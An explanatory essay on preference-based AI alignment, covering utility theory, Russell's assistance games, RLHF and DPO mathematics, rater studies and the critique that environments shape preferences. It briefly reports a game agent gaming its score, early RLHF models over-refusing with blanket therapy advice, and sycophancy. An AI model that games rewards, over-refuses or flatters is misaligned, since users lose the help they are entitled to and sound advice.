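# Aligning AI with human preferences, and the objection that preferences are shaped by their environment

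## What does it mean to align an AI with human preferences?

AI alignment is the field of research that aims to make AI systems act in accordance with people's goals or values. It involves a technical question, how to give a machine an objective that it will reliably pursue, and a normative question, what that objective should be. The usual answer to the normative question is preference matching, the view that an AI is aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences. This view comes from economics and decision theory, and it underlies the methods companies use to train chatbots. Critics object that preferences depend on the environment in which people form them, so an AI could match a person's preferences perfectly and still serve that person badly.

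Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things an AI might align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Instructions fail because a machine can follow them too literally, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent that researchers had trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Preferences seem to avoid this problem because they concern what a person wants from a request, however it is worded.

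### Preference, utility and reward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Knowing that someone ranks tea above coffee doesn't tell us why. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the word can also mean different things: a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. For example, a dieter can like cake more than fruit, judge fruit to be the better choice, and pick either on a given afternoon.

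A utility function turns a ranking into numbers. Suppose someone prefers soup to salad and salad to toast. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 30, 5 and 1, but the two sets imply different choices when chance is involved. Suppose the person can have either salad for certain or a coin toss between soup and toast. Under the first set, the coin toss has an average utility of 2, the same as salad, so the person is indifferent. Under the second, it averages 15.5 against salad's 5, so the person takes the gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences over such gambles satisfy a few axioms (for instance, that the person can rank every pair of options and never ranks them in a circle), then the person always chooses as if maximising the average value of some utility function, called expected utility. Utility in this sense summarises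 a ranking, and whether it also measures how well someone's life is going is a separate question.

Reward is the version of utility that AI researchers mostly work with. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal as it can. The signal arrives step by step, and the utility of a whole course of events is the sum:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

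Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action taken in it, and R is the reward. The sum is convenient, but it can't easily represent some preferences. For example, someone may love curry but not want it five nights in a row. A fixed score for curry can't express that preference unless the description of each evening includes the earlier dinners. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about the desire to keep a promise. Using a single number also assumes that the person can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a materially secure one without political freedom. A person may be unable to call either option better and yet not regard them as equal.

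### Revealed, stated, second-order and informed preferences

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone does. A man who watches crime series every evening, when he could as easily watch documentaries, reveals a preference for crime series. A stated preference is one that someone reports when asked, as when a commuter says in a survey that she would rather cycle to work than drive. A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. A smoker who wants cigarettes, for example, may also want to stop wanting them. An informed preference is what a person would prefer with relevant knowledge, experience and time to reflect. A tenant might pick a flat for its quiet street, but he would have picked another if he had known that a nightclub was about to open next door.

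An AI that tracked one of these could act differently from an AI that tracked another. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, connects this to what psychologists call the attitude-behaviour gap, the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do, which researchers have documented since the 1930s. Neither what people say nor what they do automatically shows their true preference. The commuter who says she prefers cycling but drives may be deceiving herself, or she may have no safe road to cycle on. Second-order and informed preferences are even harder to identify, since a click or a purchase carries almost no information about either.

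The kind of preference a reward function captures depends on how researchers learn it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, recovers revealed preferences. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), methods that try to remove the effect of cognitive biases might count as attempts to recover informed preferences.

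Even revealed preferences require a theory of mistakes, since people do not always pick what they like best. The most common such theory in alignment research is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability that a person makes choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one dinner is worth one unit more than another, a person with β = 0 chooses at random, a person with β = 1 picks the better dinner about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. The model treats errors as random, but people also err systematically, for example by overweighting losses. We cannot tell from behaviour alone which choices were errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that the same record of choices is also compatible with the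 person trying to frustrate their own preferences.

### The preferentist approach

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took the word "preferentist" from the philosophy of welfare and applied it to a cluster of four theses:

1. Human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
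3. For an AI to be aligned with a single person, it should act so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. For an AI to be aligned with several people, it should act so as to maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

Few researchers defend all four theses, but most approaches to alignment assume at least two. The first allows researchers to infer people's preferences from their choices. The second requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't test which are worth having, so someone who wants salted caramel for breakfast is as rational as someone who wants porridge, provided the rest of their ranking is consistent. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports the fourth. If the AI and all the people obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and share the same beliefs, and if the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, then the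 AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs.

The third thesis, preference matching, holds that being aligned with a person consists in satisfying that person's preferences. On this view, an AI that has correctly learned what someone prefers and acts to bring it about is aligned with them, and nothing further is required. The thesis does not specify which of a person's preferences count, or from what time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, in practice, most methods fill this gap by assuming that preferences are static (they stay the same over time) and asocial (they do not depend on other people or on social norms).

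They accept preference matching for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking maths homework, where people usually know how they want to trade price against quality or time against comfort, and a reward function can capture the trade-off well enough. They object to using it for an assistant that accompanies someone across their whole life, and would instead use standards suited to the assistant's role.

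### Russell's version

The best-known statement of preference matching is in computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell restates its three principles in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. By "preferences" he means whatever a person might care about, however far in the future.

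Russell's second principle departs from earlier practice. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and the machine pursues it, so if they write it wrongly, the machine will defend the wrong goal. Russell's alternative is an assistance game between a person and a robot. In the basic version, the robot's only goal is to maximise the payoffs, but only the person knows what they are. The robot starts with a probability for each hypothesis about the person and revises it as it observes their behaviour. For example, a cooking robot might assign equal probability to its owner liking spicy food and liking mild food. It might also estimate that an owner who likes mild food would leave a chilli dish unfinished 80% of the time, and one who likes spicy food 20% of the time. If the owner leaves the dish unfinished, the probability that they like mild food rises from 50%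 to 80%.

This uncertainty makes the robot safer. A robot that is unsure what a person prefers has no incentive to stop that person from switching it off, because the attempt is evidence that the robot was about to do something the person didn't want. This argument holds only if the robot can get more evidence about the person's preferences. Otherwise, it could average over its hypotheses and maximise the result, and it would behave like a machine with a fixed objective.

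The robot, though, is uncertain only about what the preferences are. The first principle already settles that satisfying them is the right thing to do, and nothing the robot observes about its owner can change that.

### How standard the framing is

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how far preferences dominate the field. They started with four highly cited papers on training AI with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citations, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines "value" and whether it treats values as revealed preferences or as prescribed principles. Each question had two possible answers plus "not applicable".

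| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators agreed | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Values" neither defined nor described | 79% | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.467 |
| Values treated as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.541 |
| Utility maximisation used | 87% | 84.2% | 0.365 |
| Values treated as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.133 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between annotators after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It tends to be low when one answer dominates, so the figures are a little better than they look. Still, two readers of the same paper disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it defined "value", so the 79% figure is uncertain. The finding that half the papers treat values as static is nearly useless, while the finding about preferences is more reliable. The review puts average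 agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rows of its table average about 70%.

The 82% is also less surprising than it sounds, because papers that cite the founding work on learning from human preferences will tend to use human preferences. The reviewers did the coding themselves, and one of their starting points was the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The figure supports only the claim that preferences are the default in the line of research that led to today's chatbots. In a survey of the value alignment literature, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) instead define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines that aims to express and implement abstract values. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), existing efforts rely heavily on preferences even though a consensus is emerging that revealed preferences are not enough.

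### Why researchers use preferences anyway

The most obvious reason to align AI with preferences rather than values is that preferences produce data. People click, buy, rate and compare, and most can say which of two dinners they liked better before they can write down a rule for good dinners. Values don't produce such convenient data. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel, who does separate values from preferences, for defining values too vaguely to build on. An engineer who has to train a system this year will therefore use preferences, because they can be measured.

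There is also a moral reason for an AI to learn from its users. People disagree deeply about how to live, and a company that wrote its own view of the good life into an assistant used by millions would be imposing that view on them. Learning from users seems to avoid this. Gabriel takes the worry about imposition seriously but doubts that learning from people removes it, because somebody must still decide whose behaviour the AI learns from and whether to exclude, say, people who are manifestly cruel. He adds that what people choose does not settle what they ought to choose. The designer's values therefore still shape the AI through the selection of data, though arguably less than if the designer had written the rules.

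The focus on preferences also comes from economics. Economists have long used preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare, reasoning that people are usually the best judges of their own good, or at least better judges than officials. Li notes the standard criticism that preferences can rest on false information. Treating welfare this way lets researchers use a developed mathematics of choice under uncertainty. Reinforcement learning, which maximises a sum of rewards, fits that mathematics with hardly any adjustment.

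### A meal-planning assistant

Suppose an assistant plans dinners for a user who grew up on very sweet, very salty food. She scores each meal out of ten, giving ribs in a sugary glaze with chips a nine and lentil soup with greens a four. Her scores are sincere and consistent, and she doesn't particularly want different tastes. After a month the assistant predicts her scores well and fills the week with glazed meat, instant noodles and dessert. By the third preferentist thesis, it is aligned with her. An assistant built on Russell's principles would be more cautious but arrive at much the same menu, because each consistent score reduces its uncertainty about what she prefers. Neither assistant has misread an instruction or exploited a loophole.

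The objection is that her scores partly reflect the food she was given as a child. With a different childhood, she might have scored the same dinners in the opposite order, and an assistant serving the opposite menu would then have counted as equally aligned. By satisfying her scores, the assistant preserves the effects of that early diet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask more generally how an AI should assist someone whose preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, and Russell lists the plasticity of human preferences among the open problems for his own proposal.

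## How are preferences turned into a training target?

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to be useful. The second stage, post-training, is everything developers do to the model afterwards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using preferences at this stage. It converts people's comparisons of a model's outputs into a numerical score, then trains the model to produce outputs that score highly.

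### From comparisons to a policy

The model writes two replies to a prompt x, and a rater picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because judging an answer is easier than writing one, as Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Some interfaces also let raters record how much better the chosen reply is, but almost every developer keeps only which reply won.

Developers then train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). To connect scores with choices they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

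P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers the winner y_w to the loser y_l. If their scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as the winner's score increases relative to the loser's. This is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options, with the reliability parameter set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

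In the last step, developers train the chatbot against the reward model. AI researchers call the chatbot's rule for choosing replies its policy, written π, and the policy it had before this step the reference policy, π_ref. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the chatbot's replies. The second is a penalty for departing from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every reply the same probability and grows as they come apart. Without a penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring reply, including replies that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The weight β sets how much each departure costs. (It has nothing to do with the β in Boltzmann rationality.)

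This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. Z(x) scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. When β is small, slight differences in score produce very large differences in the factor.

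### The meal planner in numbers

Suppose a company trains the meal-planning assistant on the judgments of a pool of raters. The numbers that follow are invented. For one prompt, the model starts out proposing a sweetened dinner plan half the time and a plain one the other half. If 70% of the raters prefer the sweetened plan, the reward model fits this split best when σ(gap) = 0.7, so it scores the sweetened plan higher by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

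With this gap, the solution above gives odds of (0.7/0.3) raised to the power 1/β that the trained model proposes the sweetened plan. At β = 1 the model proposes it 70% of the time, matching the split among the raters. At β = 0.5 the odds are squared, and at β = 0.1 they are raised to the tenth power. A second company follows the same procedure but hires raters who are used to less sugar, and 45% of them prefer the sweetened plan.

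| Penalty weight β | Sweetened plan proposed, raters split 70/30 | Sweetened plan proposed, raters split 45/55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 60% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 12% |

The two pools' tastes differ by 25 percentage points, but at β = 0.1 the two assistants differ by 88. No rater made a mistake, and both companies followed the procedure correctly. If the raters' tastes come from the food around them, then that food determines which dinner the users get, and optimisation has turned a modest majority into a near-certainty. The starting model gives little protection when the penalty is this weak. Even if it had proposed the sweetened plan only 1% of the time, training on the first pool at β = 0.1 would have raised that to 98%.

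The 70% figure also doesn't show whether the raters were unsure or divided. Every rater may have been unsure and leaned slightly towards sugar, or 70% may have been sure of one plan and 30% equally sure of the other. The reward model assigns the same gap of 0.85 in both cases, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement as random variation around a single shared score. In the second case, the 30% and any users like them get the plan they firmly reject.

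The calculation is simplified. Real models choose among an enormous number of replies, the reward model only approximates the raters, and developers usually stop training before the policy reaches the optimum. But researchers have seen something like this magnification in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Raters had presumably liked such caution in some conversations, and the models then showed it in nearly all. The researchers blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by training on a larger fraction of prompts that tested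 helpfulness.

### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually shortened to DPO, that trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x)

So any policy implies a set of scores, namely the ones for which it would be the best policy. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and in that gap the term with Z(x), which is hard to compute, cancels out. What remains is a loss that depends only on the chatbot and its starting version:

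loss = −ln σ(β · ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Minimising it raises the probability of winning replies and lowers that of losing ones, relative to the starting model. In the meal case at β = 0.1, the average loss is lowest when the log-odds of the sweetened plan are 8.5, since 0.1 × 8.5 = 0.85. Log-odds of 8.5 correspond to 99.98%, so the assistant proposes the same dinners as before. The two methods are equivalent at the optimum, but with limited data they can produce different results. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how well the new method generalises to prompts unlike those in its training data. Dropping the reward model does not reduce the raters' influence, because the same comparisons still determine the result.

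### Who the raters are and what they know

InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, is the best-documented early case. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI recruited about 40 people for it through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's own account, says the researchers chose raters with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore favor a reply to a risky request under one instruction and reject it under the other.

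The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI's researchers call these rates quite high. At these rates, about a quarter of the comparisons could have gone the other way if a different member of the group had judged them. The rates also don't measure how often people outside the two groups, such as a retired farmer or a teenager in another country, would have agreed with the raters.

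*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that OpenAI scored prospective annotators partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, with 75% as a soft cut-off, and that the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In the same year as OpenAI's work, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement. We should therefore expect Anthropic's data to depend more on the raters' backgrounds and OpenAI's to depend more on the researchers'.

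Raters also judge things they know little about. Someone comparing two dinner plans on a screen hasn't tried either one, let alone followed it for ten years. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether such judgments reflect preferences at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both kinds of answer in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by finding cases where one person had rated very similar items. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. One rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on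 three occasions. Another gave two wordings of the same request, for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0.

This instability did not average out. In PluriHarms, more consistent raters scored prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters aren't necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. Their evidence on wording is also limited, because only three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms had the same meaning. Still, the instability is a problem for anyone who describes the training target as what people prefer. Raters' backgrounds explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a company couldn't solve the problem by hiring from a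 different group.

### The interface

Lambert describes collecting preferences with an eight-point scale that has no midpoint, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or a thumbs-up button. A scale without a tie forces raters to favor one option even when they see no difference, and a thumbs-up button does not record what the alternative was.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how far the interface can shift recorded preferences when the underlying goal stays the same. Participants learned the scoring of a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, losing a point for every move, gaining one for each coin and earning 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. A path can be judged by the points the vehicle collects along it, called partial return, or by how far its moves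 fall short of the best available decisions, called regret. The two measures often disagree. For example, a path that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination does well on partial return but badly on regret.

The researchers tried to push people towards one standard or the other by displaying the relevant number next to each path, teaching people to calculate it, or rewording the question. In the rewording experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

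| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards judging by points | Shift towards judging by decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number shown on screen | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Question reworded | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved people towards a standard it was not meant to encourage. The changes also affected what an algorithm learned. Reward functions that the researchers fitted to the altered answers led to near-optimal play more often in most conditions, although teaching people to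 count points made the result worse.

The results for showing the number and for training are solid, while those for rewording are weak. The statistical tests compare individual answers, so with nine people in a group, one or two unusual participants could produce a small effect. Paths through a grid are also very different from chatbot replies, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the standards they compared mostly coincide when people rate a single reply. The participants had the same goal throughout, and the experiments changed only how they expressed it. The experiments therefore support the claim that a dataset of preferences depends partly on what the company showed people on screen and how it trained them, but they don't settle whether surroundings change what people want.

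### The date

Companies collect ratings and train on them later, sometimes repeatedly. *Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, measured how much people's answers change over time. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and the number of past violent crimes. Participants took part in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks and judged 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

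On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient and least consistent when the features favoured different patients. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

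Keswani and colleagues then trained predictive models on the answers, including a neural network that used the Bradley–Terry formula. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can accurately predict a person who answers the same question in two ways. More informatively, when the researchers trained the network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group grew significantly over time in three of four cases.

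Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later answers, or they may have got tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from people's choices alone and would also have to collect their reasons. Two weeks is short compared with the years it can take to get used to a diet, a newspaper or a circle of friends, so the study probably captures only a small part of how much preferences change.

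### Do raters report what they want?

Defenders of RLHF can reply that much of this misdescribes what raters do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point, though they are critics of preference matching. A rater who compares two chatbot replies is usually judging something like how well each one follows the instructions, not which one she would like to receive. Philosophers call this a judgment of goodness of a kind. Someone who dislikes opera, for example, can still tell a good soprano from a poor one. On this account, the target of training is a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and preferences are only the data from which a machine learns it. A rater with a sweet tooth could then mark down a sugary menu for a diabetic user as easily as anyone else.

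Much rating does consist of applying a given standard, and the rater's background matters least when that standard is precise. If the instruction is to prefer the plan with less than 30 grams of added sugar a day, the rater's childhood makes no difference. But someone had to choose the figure of 30 grams, and raters seldom get instructions that precise. As Coyne notes, InstructGPT's general instructions told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, their community's views or their own. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If a user has named no goal, a rater asked which of two dinner plans is more helpful has little to go on except her own idea of a good dinner.

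Coyne's analysis separates three roles that raters can have, which helps show how much protection the reply offers. First, raters may extend the judgment of the company's staff to cases the staff have no time to consider, so the staff's surroundings matter more than they otherwise would and the raters' matter less. Second, raters may provide evidence about some fact, such as whether a response would do harm. Using many raters helps with this if their errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem, the result that a majority of fairly reliable judges is more likely to be right than any one of them, depends on the same condition. People who grew up with the same food tend to make the same errors about it, and hiring a thousand more of them won't cancel those errors out. Third, raters may have authority of their own as a representative sample of the public. The sample then represents the public's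 preferences as they are, including any effects of the public's surroundings.

Companies also set the standard before rating begins. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that companies instruct raters on how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or collapse the disagreements that remain. They compare RLHF to content moderation as much as to a survey. If they are right, the assumptions of a small group of employees have more influence, relative to the raters' tastes, than the meal example suggests.

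The reply does not cover feedback from users at all. Lambert's examples of preference data include pairs of replies that ChatGPT has shown to its own users and the up and down votes that many products collect. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a dessert recipe is reporting that she liked it, and her taste for sugar goes straight into the data. (Approval of this kind can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.)

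### How much of post-training still uses preferences

Preference data has lost some of its importance since 2022. For a maths problem or a piece of code, developers can reward a model for reaching the correct answer or passing a test, without using anyone's preferences. Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. He divides post-training by type of task but does not estimate what share of it depends on preferences. Coyne still calls RLHF the dominant method for aligning language models with human judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preference data may become less important as other training methods spread, but they consider it central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

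Lambert notes that AI developers normally keep their instructions to raters private and that contracts often forbid them to release the data. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and judge that the company discloses too little for anyone to evaluate whose views its models reflect. Demand for human comparisons appears to remain large. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000. He also reports that Arena, which grew out of a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

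Some of what developers call preference data no longer comes from people's preferences. For example, a program can ask a model to describe the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lower-case letters and once without, and mark the lower-case version as the winner. In other cases a language model rates the responses, which costs far less than hiring people. The model may apply written principles, such as the constitutions some companies publish, but as Coyne points out, its understanding of a word like "harmful" comes from its pre-training text. The people who wrote the text lived in particular environments, so an AI rater asked to pick the better dinner may reproduce the tastes most common in that text.

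## Why would the origin of a preference count against it?

A reward model gives a taste for sugar the same weight whether the rater acquired it over a lifetime of varied meals or in a childhood with one shop that sold mostly sweets. Critics of preference matching think the difference matters. Their objection has five premises:

1. The environments in which people grow up and live partly cause their preferences.
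2. Some of these environments are poor in information, options or nourishment.
3. Preferences that people form in a poor environment can be poor guides to their own good.
4. An AI that matches such preferences serves the distortion and not the person.
5. By serving the distortion, the AI helps to keep the poor environment in place.

Without the last premise, the conclusion is that satisfying someone's preferences isn't enough for alignment. Adding that premise leads to the conclusion that satisfying them can do harm, because the next users will form their preferences in the same surroundings.

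The premises that environments partly cause preferences and that an AI helps to keep a poor environment in place are empirical, so researchers could test both without taking any view on what is good for people. The claim that some environments are poor is only nearly empirical, because a researcher who counts the shops selling fresh vegetables in a district still has to decide how few is too few. The claim that the resulting preferences can be poor guides to a person's good is normative, because it requires a standard for her good other than what she prefers. Anyone who believes that a person's good is simply the satisfaction of her preferences will reject that claim, whatever studies of diet show. For those who accept it, the conclusion about AI follows from the definition of preference matching, provided that real systems track people's preferences closely enough for this to matter.

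The word "can" matters because it means that some cases are enough to support the argument. This makes the argument hard to refute, but it leaves open how common those cases are and whether the user of the meal-planning assistant is one of them.

### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* gives the best-known account of how a lack of options can undermine a preference. In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes tells himself they are sour. Elster was criticizing the kind of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, shutting the fox out of the vineyard does him no harm, since he doesn't want the grapes. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he can't have them, so it is hard to use his preference to justify shutting him out.

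Elster called this an adaptive preference. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the adjustment happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of having a desire one cannot fulfil. The fable combines two cases. If the fox believes the grapes are sour, he has made a mistake that he could correct by tasting one. But if he has only stopped wanting grapes, he has made no mistake, his preferences are fully satisfied, and better information would not help him.

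A Stoic or a Buddhist may also end up wanting only what she can have, but she changes her desires deliberately, whereas the fox's desires changed without his awareness. Elster objects to how the preference arose, so two people could want the same modest things and only one of them would have an adaptive preference in his sense.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people who had never wanted more. Sen argued in the 1980s that people in lasting deprivation adjust their desires to what seems attainable and take pleasure in small mercies, so measuring how well their desires are satisfied understates how badly off they are. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers but fewer than 3% of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, although widows were among the most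 deprived people in India. The survey recorded how people described their health rather than what they preferred, so it supports Sen's point only indirectly.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described meeting severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about this. Unlike the fox, who gave up on grapes he had once wanted, these women had never expected clean water.

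Sen and Nussbaum also use a different standard from Elster's. Elster can fault the fox's preference without saying whether grapes are good for foxes, whereas Sen and Nussbaum hold that things like health and education are good for people whether or not they want them. This lets them criticise a preference even when the person never gave up an earlier desire, but they have to say which goods count and who decides. Nussbaum drew up a list, while Sen declined to fix one.

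### Markets and questions

The economist Samuel Bowles argued in a 1998 article that markets and other economic institutions affect people's values, tastes and personalities as well as distributing goods. Economists call preferences shaped this way endogenous. Such preferences make it hard to judge an institution by how well it satisfies people, because the institution has influenced what those people want.

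Imagine a town that could have either a supermarket selling mostly ready meals or a daily market selling fresh food. After ten years with the supermarket, most residents prefer ready meals, but they would have preferred fresh food after ten years with the market. If the council asks which of the two satisfies residents better, the answer will be whichever one they have. This can happen even if nobody in the town is deprived or mistaken. Bowles's point therefore means that the residents' preferences can't serve as a neutral test of the shops that helped produce them, though it doesn't cast doubt on any particular preference.

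The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the preference people express can depend on which question they are asked. In experiments published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets. For example, one bet might give a 95% chance of winning $4 and the other a 24% chance of winning $16, so that each is worth about $3.80 on average. Many people choose the safer bet when asked to pick one, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when asked what each is worth to them. The usual explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize, because it is also in dollars, while people choosing pay more attention to the odds. It is not obvious that either answer is the real preference.

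Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude from results like these, in *Constructive Alignment*, that eliciting a preference affects how it forms. On this view, the environment that shapes preferences includes the rating screen. This effect is also hard to call distortion, because if a person had no preference until someone asked, the question can't have distorted one.

### How surroundings act on preferences

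These writers describe several different processes, and an AI would have to treat them differently. When someone adapts to a lack of options, her ranking of the options she has may be sound, but an AI can learn very little from her silence about the others. A user who never asks for fresh fish may dislike it, or she may have lived where nobody sold it. A system that learns only from her requests can't distinguish these cases without offering her fish.

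Through habituation, people come to like what they often eat or hear. The user who grew up on sweet food may enjoy glazed ribs as much as her scores suggest, so facts about sugar may not change her mind. Each dinner the assistant serves then adds to her habituation. The assistant also can't assume that her score for a first bowl of lentil soup predicts her score for the twentieth.

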